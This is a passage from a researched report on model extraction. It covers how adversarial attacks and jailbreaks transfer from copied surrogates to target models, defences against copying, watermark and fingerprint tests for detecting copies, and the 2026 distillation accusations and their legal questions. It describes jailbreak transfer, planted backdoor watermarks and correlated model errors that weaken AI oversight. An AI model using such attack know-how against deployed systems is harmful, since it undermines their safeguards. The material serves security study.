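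The evidence for chat models is similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that among 20 open-weight chat models, those with more similar internal representations tended to share more weaknesses. Training one model on another's answers to benign requests increased both the similarity and the shared weaknesses. So even if a model refuses every harmful request, its answers to benign ones may still reveal something about its weaknesses. But imitation can also damage a surrogate's own safeguards, so a weakness found in the surrogate may not exist in the target.

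### When transfer fails

An attacker cannot tell from an average transfer rate whether a particular attack will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that this makes transfer a poor tool for anyone who cannot risk failure. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of detection.

One experiment used a surrogate and 100 targets that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. An adversarial example from the surrogate fooled a target 8% of the time on average for handwritten digits and 36% for CIFAR-10 photographs. An example rarely fooled nearly all the targets. A repeat of the photograph test used a second surrogate with different starting weights. Among the matching examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates' results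 agreed only 27% of the time.

The averages are low partly because the attack produced examples very close to the surrogate's boundary. By the gradient argument, a step just long enough to fool the surrogate will often be too short to fool a target whose gradient points in another direction. Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes that went well past the boundary and found much more transfer between digit classifiers. When Katzir and Elovici used the same digit examples against random forests, the average success rate was 74%, which fits the finding that small changes to many pixels easily fool decision trees.

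Transfer was also more predictable than the phrase "practically impossible to predict" implies. Some digit images were evidently easier targets than others, since success rates varied far more between images (a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the examples) than between different attacks on the same image (0.02). More importantly, the surrogates had not been extracted from the targets. Extraction should make a surrogate's boundaries more like its target's, and a copier who can query the target can usually see whether an attack has worked. Unpredictability is a stronger objection where the owner can see every attempt or the attacker has only one chance.

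*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that take both images and text, and found little or no transfer of attacks that used images. Attacks worked on the models the researchers had built them for but not on others, even those with the same vision or language component. The exceptions were highly similar models, such as versions of one model from nearby stages of its training, and transfer faded as training continued.

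Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that such transfer is impossible, and they could not fully explain why it was so much rarer than between image classifiers. They also did not train any model on another's answers, so their results are a baseline for transfer without extraction. A copy of such a model might have to resemble the original very closely to be useful to an attacker. The later study of chat models by Angell and colleagues supports the idea that similarity matters, although it covered only text.

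A December 2025 result complicates the idea that transfer depends mainly on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared image classifiers after ordinary and adversarial training. They built attacks on eight surrogates, again without extraction, and tested them on sixteen larger targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more attacks transferred.

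| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced better attacks than ordinary surrogates on both kinds of target, even though the ordinary surrogates had been trained in the same way as the ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely less on fine texture and more on the shape and parts of an object, which other models also use. Another possible explanation is Demontis and colleagues' finding about smooth surrogates, since adversarial training tends to make a model's loss smoother.

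The columns are not directly comparable. The adversarially trained models were right on only 50% to 72% of unaltered images, so part of the 13.16% figure reflects lower accuracy before any attack. Those models had also trained against changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale, while the attacks used up to 16, so the experiment does not show that robust targets are easy to fool with changes of the size they were trained to resist.

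The result suggests that when an extracted surrogate loses the target's robustness, attacks built on it also work less well against the target. Goldblum and colleagues found that ordinary imitation often fails to pass on robustness. A surrogate without it would resemble the ordinary surrogates in the table, whose attacks left robust targets with 48.09% accuracy. Nobody has yet confirmed this with surrogates extracted from the same targets.

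### Coarser and noisier answers as a defence

The target's owner can try to make the surrogate less like the target by having the target return less informative answers. He et al. tested two such defenses, hard labels and random noise, on their four BERT targets. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fooled each target, with the target's accuracy in brackets.

| Target's answers | Trustpilot reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Blog posts |
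|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 48.6 (85.5) | 35.5 (95.6) | 47.5 (94.5) | 64.9 (97.1) |
| Hard labels | 40.2 (85.5) | 21.6 (95.6) | 33.0 (94.5) | 51.4 (97.1) |
| Moderate noise | 49.7 (85.4) | 25.4 (95.5) | 35.4 (94.3) | 52.2 (95.4) |
| Strong noise | 28.3 (63.2) | 16.6 (87.8) | 20.0 (76.4) | 32.8 (62.2) |

Strong noise gave the most protection but made the service much worse. The target's accuracy on blog posts fell from 97.1% to 62.2%. The surrogate trained on the noisy answers reached 81.8%, higher than the service it copied. Random errors tend to average out in training, so the noise harmed honest users more than the attacker.

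Returning only hard labels reduced successful attacks by 17% to 39% without changing any of the target's decisions, but customers lost the confidence scores. Moderate noise reduced attacks about as much on three tasks, with a small loss of accuracy, but did not help on Trustpilot reviews. Flattening the probabilities with a high temperature increased successful attacks on all four tasks, probably because it makes the target's ranking of the unlikely labels easier to see.

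None of these measures stopped the attacks. Papernot and colleagues succeeded when the target returned only hard labels, and Wallace and colleagues succeeded against translation services, which return only text. Hard labels probably protect better against a copier with few queries, who has less chance to locate the decision boundary.

Wallace and colleagues tried a more selective defence. For each sentence, the target generated 100 alternative translations and kept those close enough to its original answer. It then returned the one most likely to steer a surrogate's training in the wrong direction. In one setting, the defence lowered the target's BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the surrogate's from 34.5 to 32.7. The share of attacks that transferred fell from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how far the alternatives could differ from the original answer.

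Even between models trained on separate data, 11.5% of attacks transferred. Measured against that baseline, the defence removed about 20% to 40% of the transfer that imitation had added. It could not remove the rest without making the surrogate less like the target than an independent model would be. It also requires much more computation for every answer.

Hiding the target's gradients does not help either. Papernot and colleagues' attack got past defences that make adversarial examples harder to compute on the target, because the attacker used the surrogate's gradients instead. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such defences can leave the decision boundary almost where it was. According to the gradient argument, a smaller gradient in the target weakens every attack, whatever the surrogate, but only if the target has actually become less sensitive to small changes.

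## Can shared flaws prove that a model was copied?

A surrogate shares more of the target's weaknesses than an independent model does, so an owner can use those weaknesses to look for copies. If copies share a flaw with the target and independent models rarely do, finding that flaw in a suspect model is evidence of copying. A set of test inputs chosen to detect such flaws is called a fingerprint. Its value depends on how often copies match the target and how often independent models do. The rate for independent models is usually harder to establish.

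### How much does a match prove?

Suppose an owner has 20 inputs to which the target gives odd answers, and a suspect gives the same odd answer to 15 of them. If an independent model matches on each input with probability p, and the inputs are unrelated to each other, the chance of at least 15 matches is

C(20, 15) p¹⁵(1 − p)⁵ + C(20, 16) p¹⁶(1 − p)⁴ + … + p²⁰,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 20. For p = 0.3 this is about 1 in 23,000, and for p = 0.6 it is about 1 in 8. The suspect did the same thing in both cases, so the base rate p decides whether the result is damning or unremarkable.

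The figure of 1 in 23,000 is the chance that an independent model would score this high, not the chance that the suspect is independent. The second chance also depends on how copies tend to score and how likely copying was before the test. If copies match 85% of the time, a score of exactly 15 is about 2,750 times as likely from a copy as from an independent model when p = 0.3, but only 1.4 times as likely when p = 0.6. Testing more suspects also makes a false alarm more likely. An owner who tests 1,000 independent models at p = 0.3 has about a 4% chance of finding at least one that scores 15 or more.

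An average base rate can hide independent models that match the target much more often than the rest. Suppose nine in ten independent models match 27% of the time, and the other one in ten match 60% of the time because they share a base model or training data with the target. The average is still about 30%, but the chance that a randomly chosen independent model reaches 15 matches rises to about 1 in 80.

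Testing more inputs helps only if the base rate is right. Suppose a suspect model again matches on 75% of inputs, this time 75 of 100. The chance of an independent model matching on at least that many is about 1 in 840 if independent models match 60% of the time, but about 1 in 6 if the true rate is 70%.

### How often do independent models match?

For language models, a base rate of 60% is realistic when the test consists of ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question with three wrong options incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair agreed more often than the random rate. A shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points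 more agreement, and a shared architecture with about 8.

A test of this kind could be badly wrong. The Google and Writer models have no known link but gave near-identical wrong answers, so any fingerprint made from those questions would mark one as a copy of the other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that removes the agreement due to accuracy:

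(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. In the earlier worked example, this calculation gives the same values as the correlation between errors, 0.78 for surrogate A and 0 for independent model B. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

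Goel and colleagues found that, by this measure, the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models improve. A base rate measured on older, weaker models is therefore probably too low for a current suspect model.

When a model introduces itself by another model's name, that is weak evidence of copying, for a similar reason. People post chat transcripts on public web pages, and a developer who collects those pages may train on another assistant's introductions without querying that assistant. Such text can also come from paid annotators, some of whom use ChatGPT to do their work (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*).

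An owner who wants stronger evidence has to find flaws that independent models do not share, or plant some.

### Adversarial examples that only copies share

Many adversarial examples also transfer between independent models. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for what they call conferrable examples, which fool the target and its surrogates but not independent models.

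The owner first trains 18 surrogates on the target's answers and 18 independent models on true labels. A search then alters each image slightly to raise its score for some wrong label, where the score is

(share of surrogates that give the label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it).

With 18 surrogates and 18 independent models, an image that fools 17 of the surrogates and 3 of the independent models scores 0.79, which is the share of surrogates it fools (0.94) times the share of independent models it doesn't (0.83). Lukas and colleagues kept only images that scored at least 0.95, so each one had to fool every surrogate and no independent model. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong label as the target on these images and compares the result with a threshold.

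The images were less effective at separating surrogates from independent models when tested on models that had not been used in the search. With the smallest alterations to the images, new surrogates of a CIFAR-10 classifier matched the target 85% of the time, and new independent models matched it 42% of the time. With the largest alterations, the rates were 98% and 75%. If the owner had only 20 inputs, an independent model with a 42% match rate would have about a 0.3% chance of matching on 15 or more. At a 75% match rate, the chance would be about 60%.

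Lukas and colleagues used a fingerprint of 100 inputs, and in a small test every new surrogate scored higher than every new independent model. An earlier fingerprint made from adversarial examples barely separated the two groups, with match rates of 17.6% for surrogates and 16.3% for independent models.

Independent models often matched the target, even though random guessing would give a match rate of only 10%. This was partly because many of the images led the target to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and another classifier that mislabels a cat is also likely to call it a dog. The independent models had also trained on the same photographs as the target. Models trained on a different collection matched less often.

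The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, extraction from hard labels and a change of architecture. It also survived when the copier had true labels for half of the images. Adversarial training removed it. Surrogates trained this way were as accurate as the target but matched only 15% of the time, at a setting where independent models matched more than half the time. A low match rate therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied.

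The fingerprint also disappeared when the copier started from a network pretrained on other photographs and used CIFAR-10 images as queries. This may be the more serious weakness, since most copiers start from a pretrained base model and would remove the fingerprint without intending to.

### Traces of the target's training data

A classifier tends to place its training examples further from its decision boundaries than similar examples it was not trained on. A surrogate trained on the target's answers inherits some of this pattern, just as it can reveal which private records the target trained on. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses this pattern as a test of ownership.

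The owner takes some of the target's private training images and an equal number of images that the target never saw. Starting from each image, the tester moves in a random direction in equal steps until the suspect's label changes, and records the distance, collecting thirty distances per image. A small network that the owner trained on the target's behaviour converts these distances into a score for how much the image looks like training data. A t-test then checks whether the private images' scores differ significantly from those of the other images.

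The average score of many images can be decisive even though one image reveals very little. Suppose the scores of private images differ from the rest by half a standard deviation on average. With n images of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the difference is 1.1 standard errors when n is 10 and 3.5 when n is 100.

The table gives p-values from tests that revealed 10 private images. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the suspect model had learned nothing from the private data. The tester saw only the suspect model's labels.

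| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own weights, fine-tuned | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Surrogate trained on probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Surrogate trained on hard labels | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

The test is much better at detecting stolen weights than at detecting a surrogate trained on the model's answers. On CIFAR-100, 10 images were not enough to identify an extracted surrogate. The p-values fell to about 0.01 when the tester had access to the suspect's weights. In most of the cases that Maini and colleagues studied, the test needed fewer than 50 private images to reach a false alarm rate of 1%. They expect it to become less reliable if the copier fine-tunes the surrogate on different data.

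Because the test detects the training data rather than the model, it could also flag an honest developer who had collected the same records. The control model in the table was trained on a separate data set, so it does not cover this case. The problem would arise constantly with language models, because competing developers collect many of the same web pages.

### Watermarks tied to the main task

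An owner can also plant a flaw to help identify copies of the model. This kind of backdoor is called a watermark. For example, the target model might label a picture of a "1" as a "9" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. Ordinary training wouldn't teach an independent model to do this, so the base rate of the error is low. But extraction usually removes an ordinary watermark, just as it removes an attacker's backdoor.

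Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) found in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* that a network tends to recognise a watermark's trigger with different neurons from those it uses for its real task. Someone who queries the network only with ordinary images can therefore copy its performance on the task without copying the watermark. To prevent this, they added a term to the target's training loss that encourages it to represent marked images and ordinary images of a "9" in the same way. A surrogate that learns to recognise a "9" from the target's answers then tends to learn the watermark too.

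The table shows how often extracted surrogates gave the watermark's label, in per cent, after subtracting the rate for models without a watermark.

| Task | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Clothing, small network | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Clothing, ResNet | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| Spoken words | 3.6 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

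The entangled watermark lowered the target's accuracy by 0.81 points on average and 3 points at worst. It was hard to remove by pruning, which deletes rarely used neurons. On two of the tasks, pruning the surrogate until the watermark's success rate fell below 20% also lowered the surrogate's accuracy by more than 40 points.

Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. That standard is low for an accusation because it allows one false alarm in every 20 tests of models that were not copied. The watermark was weakest on the photographs, the hardest of these tasks. On CIFAR-10, its success rate averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so some surrogates may have retained almost none of it.

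### Marked text

The owner of a language model can mark its answers instead of the model itself. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random "green list" of possible next tokens, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose from that list. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If the list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, marked text contains more than the roughly 25% green tokens expected in unmarked text.

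Sander and colleagues showed that a surrogate trained on marked text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. They used a Llama 2 chat model to write 100,000 marked or unmarked pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned a first-generation Llama model on various mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. To test the surrogate, they ran it on other marked text from the target and counted how often it predicted a green token.

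Researchers with access to the surrogate's weights could detect the target's mark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was marked, even without knowing what the copier had asked. When they could see only the surrogate's text, about 10% of the training text had to be marked, and the test took roughly 10,000 queries. Most extraction trains the surrogate almost entirely on the target's answers, so if the owner marked every answer, the marked share would be well above both levels.

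The test can produce extreme false alarms if the tester counts marked phrases that the suspect model repeats from the tester's prompts. These repetitions add green tokens that have nothing to do with the suspect's training. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude them, surrogates trained on unmarked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With the exclusions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a model that was not trained on marked text.

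Further training weakens the signal but may not remove it. When 10% of a surrogate's training text was marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Paraphrasing the target's answers before training should weaken the signal more, because each green list depends on the exact preceding tokens. *RedAct* (2026), which plants marks in records of AI agents' work, lists paraphrasing and continued training among the ways to weaken those marks, and treats detection as evidence of reuse but not as proof. Liu and colleagues' mixed results with such signals are another reason for caution.

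Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed a mark that a surrogate learns more easily. The ordinary scheme raises every green token's score by the same amount, including tokens that a surrogate would almost never use. Their method consults a small stand-in for the surrogate. If the stand-in gives token t the probability q_t, and all the green tokens together the probability G, the method changes the target's score for t in proportion to

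q_t(1 − G) if t is green, and −q_tG if it is not.

Suppose the stand-in gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.15, and two others 0.30 and 0.05. Then G is 0.65, and the changes are 0.175 and 0.053 for the green tokens and −0.195 and −0.033 for the others. The method therefore makes its largest changes to the likely tokens, where training has the most influence.

For detection, Xu and colleagues calculate the share g of green tokens among the suspect's next tokens in n different contexts. If an independent model's expected share is 0.5, the p-value is at most

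e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

A share of 52% gives 0.45 for 1,000 contexts, which proves nothing, and about 0.0003 for 10,000.

They trained 100 surrogates on marked answers to school maths problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the surrogate came from a different model family than the stand-in, and the tester saw only its text. The new mark identified 55% of the surrogates without a false alarm, while the ordinary mark identified 24%. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

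The stronger mark substantially reduced the target's performance. The target solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% when Xu and colleagues used a weaker mark. An owner might therefore mark only answers to suspicious customers, but the signal fades as the copier mixes in more unmarked text.

### Was this language model distilled from another?

Most language models already in use carry no mark that their owners can test for, so researchers have looked for traces that ordinary distillation leaves. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences did not reliably identify a surrogate's target, but that surrogates did reproduce the target's grammatical patterns, such as its common sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

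Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. The tester collects answers from several candidate targets and measures each model's loss on them, which is lower for text that the model finds more probable. A candidate's score is

(earlier version's loss) − (suspect's loss).

Suppose the suspect's loss is 1.2 on text from candidate A and 1.0 on text from candidate B. The loss may be lower on B's text only because that text is more predictable. If the earlier version's losses were 1.6 and 1.2, the loss fell by 0.4 on A's text and only 0.2 on B's, so A is the more likely target.

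When the true target was among the candidates, the method almost always identified it. It picked the right target from four candidates for all 19 surrogates the researchers trained, and from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one test, it identified the target from 32 training examples. Without the earlier version for comparison, the suspect's loss alone never identified GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B when either was the target.

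Deciding whether any of the candidates is the target is harder. Rawat and colleagues conclude that a model was distilled only if the leading candidate beats the runner-up by more than a threshold on each of two separate sets of prompts. They measure false alarms by removing the true target from the candidates and checking whether the test then identifies another model as the target. The table compares thresholds set with and without other surrogates of the same target.

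| Target | Surrogates detected | False alarms, target used to set threshold | False alarms, new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

With a familiar target, the test missed six of the 19 surrogates and raised no false alarms, though with so few trials the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. With an unfamiliar target, it identified the wrong model in five of 19 cases. All of these suspects had been trained on another model's answers, so the results do not measure how often the test would wrongly flag a model that had not. The test also detected six of seven public surrogates of DeepSeek-R1, with no false alarms.

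The method needs the suspect's probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which an outsider may not have for a closed model. It also needs the target's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1 as the target. Owners of closed models often hide this reasoning from customers, but they could presumably supply it for a test of their own model. Unusual instructions to the target also made the method less reliable. With a special prompt format, it found the right target for only two of four surrogates, or three once the researchers showed the candidates examples of the surrogate's style.

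OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many special characters. Rawat and colleagues also tested whether replacing these characters with plain codes made the text less probable to a suspect model. The effect was 0.057 to 0.073 in four surrogates of o1 and near zero in most controls, but it reached 0.037 in one Gemma model that they did not expect to have learned from o1. The effect was statistically significant by the usual test in three Gemma controls, so they rely on its size instead and treat it only as a clue.

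Other methods control the error rate more strictly but address a different question. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the released base models from which a suspect derives. In one test with 50 candidates, two of which were related to the suspect, it included both in 96% of cases, compared with a guaranteed 95%. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides exact p-values for whether a model or text derives from a particular language model, and warns that output similarity is not always a reliable test of independence. A surrogate made by training a different base model on the target's answers is harder to trace than a modified copy of the target's weights.

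### What a sound test needs

The tester has to fix the inputs, the expected answers and the threshold before seeing the suspect model's answers. Suppose an owner tries 200 odd inputs on an independent model that matches 30% of the time. About 60 will match, and the owner could present 20 of those as a perfect score. The inputs should also be different enough to count separately. At a base rate of 30%, the chance of at least 15 matches on 20 independent inputs is about 1 in 23,000. But if the 20 inputs are really four questions in five wordings each, 15 matches may amount to three out of four, and the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 12.

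The independent models need to resemble the suspect in every way except the alleged copying. They should be about as accurate and recent, and where possible have the same base model and similar public training data. In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, independent models trained on a different image collection matched the target less often. An owner who used only those as controls would set the threshold too low and risk accusing an innocent developer who had trained on the target's collection. For language models, controls that have certainly not learned from the target are becoming difficult to find, because its answers may be widespread on the web.

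The controls must also go through the same process as the suspect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested for a text watermark in surrogates of an unmarked model, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The actual rate was slightly higher, so the paper recommends that owners include such surrogates when setting the threshold. For a mark with a secret trigger, *RedAct* recommends three negative controls: an unmarked surrogate with the trigger, a marked one without it, and a marked one with the wrong trigger. A marked surrogate with the right trigger shows whether the test can detect copying at all.

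A negative result means little unless the copier's queries covered the subject of the fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that appears in answers to maths problems, with a threshold of 22 matches out of 100. A surrogate trained on 1,000 answers, 50 of them about maths, matched on 57 test questions. Another surrogate, trained on 1,000 answers with no maths, matched on none, although it was also a copy.

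A positive result from a sound test shows that information from the target reached the suspect model, but not how. The suspect model's developer may have queried the target in secret, bought data from a contractor who did, or collected answers that other people had posted online. To tell these apart, the target's owner needs other evidence, such as records of who sent the queries.

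## What do copied flaws mean for ownership and responsibility?

In the extraction disputes of 2026, American developers and US agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The public evidence comes mainly from records of who sent the queries, not from flaws found in the finished models. Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear which laws the copiers broke, or who would be liable if a surrogate harmed someone by repeating its target's flaws.

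### What the accusers have shown

In February, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

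A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), accuses Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives minimum counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
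| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which company copied most. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also include exchanges that were not new training examples. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

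Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, a suspect model tested through its maker's online service might match Claude's odd answers perfectly because Claude was answering, not because the suspect had learned from it. Testing downloaded weights would avoid this problem.

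Neither report includes the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check who sent the queries. The reports also don't show how much Claude's answers improved the finished models. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own research, using fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described distillation as the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The advisory lists the models each company allegedly copied and the skills it wanted, but not the data behind these findings.

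Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of V3, but not the original R1. The agencies also list GPT-OSS-20B among the models Moonshot copied, though OpenAI gives away its weights.

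The advisory may not be fully independent of the companies' claims, since Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation. Months before the advisory, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The advisory makes a claim about this but gives outsiders no way to check it.

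### The replies

DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the charge in exchanges with reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. They denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which may contain other models' answers. OpenAI, however, told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

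Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a Reuters report from November 2026. By September, China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

A longer reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the United States of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the chat models Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of GPT models, and nobody called it theft. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after developers noticed. The Cursor example is weaker because Moonshot publishes Kimi's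 weights for others to build on. The article also argues that distillation cannot explain Chinese advances in model architecture, such as DeepSeek's more efficient attention methods. That is a fair objection to the claim that these companies only copy, but it has no bearing on whether they used fraudulent accounts.

### Which laws might apply?

The American companies have lobbied for new measures instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that this is because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A model owner who sued in the United States could try several existing laws, each protecting something different.

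Contract law is the simplest option because the owner doesn't have to prove that it owns the model's answers, only that a customer trained a competing model on them after agreeing not to. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a buyer like that may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The owner would also have to prove its losses and collect damages from a company abroad.

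Copyright law can override a contract claim too. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. The judge ruled that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts when its users held the copyright. A developer whose terms give customers the rights to a model's answers could face a similar objection.

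Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A target's weights and training methods can qualify, but the answers it gives customers are harder to call secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also permits reverse engineering, which extraction resembles. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of fake identities could matter. The owner's best case probably concerns hidden reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from customers and which several companies allegedly used tricks to extract from Claude.

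The scale of the copying could also help the owner. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a single quote, but a US appeals court held that taking so many might still be theft of the secret database behind them. A target's owner could argue that millions of answers similarly reveal something that no single answer does. But a copier could largely reconstruct the insurance database from its quotes, whereas a surrogate only approximates its target.

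Copyright protects original expression, not facts, ideas or methods. A US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model may have no copyright. Even if the answer is protected, a surrogate can learn how the target solves problems without reproducing its wording. A copied bias, such as a tendency to reject applicants from one postcode, is even further from protected expression, so nobody owns the copyright in it.

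The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to access information does not violate the Act merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who breaks a rule against distillation therefore probably doesn't violate the Act. Someone who uses stolen access keys, as Anthropic alleges happened, faces a much greater risk of liability. But the offence is the unauthorised access, so proving it would not make the surrogate the target owner's property.

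Maldonado (2026) thinks in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that trade secret and computer-access laws are probably not enough to stop large-scale, state-backed extraction. No court has clearly settled whether training on a competitor's model outputs infringes intellectual property.

### The ROSS ruling

The closest appellate decision concerns a human-written legal database. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. The tool's training data included memos based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS argued that this was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. It argued in part that the finished tool produced only non-infringing outputs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

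On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against ROSS. It held that copyright protects the headnotes and rejected the fair use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about training a competing platform.

They also stressed that it was not a generative AI case, since ROSS's tool found existing legal material and did not write new text. Lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) sees the ruling as a threat to AI developers. Authors Alliance's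 *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

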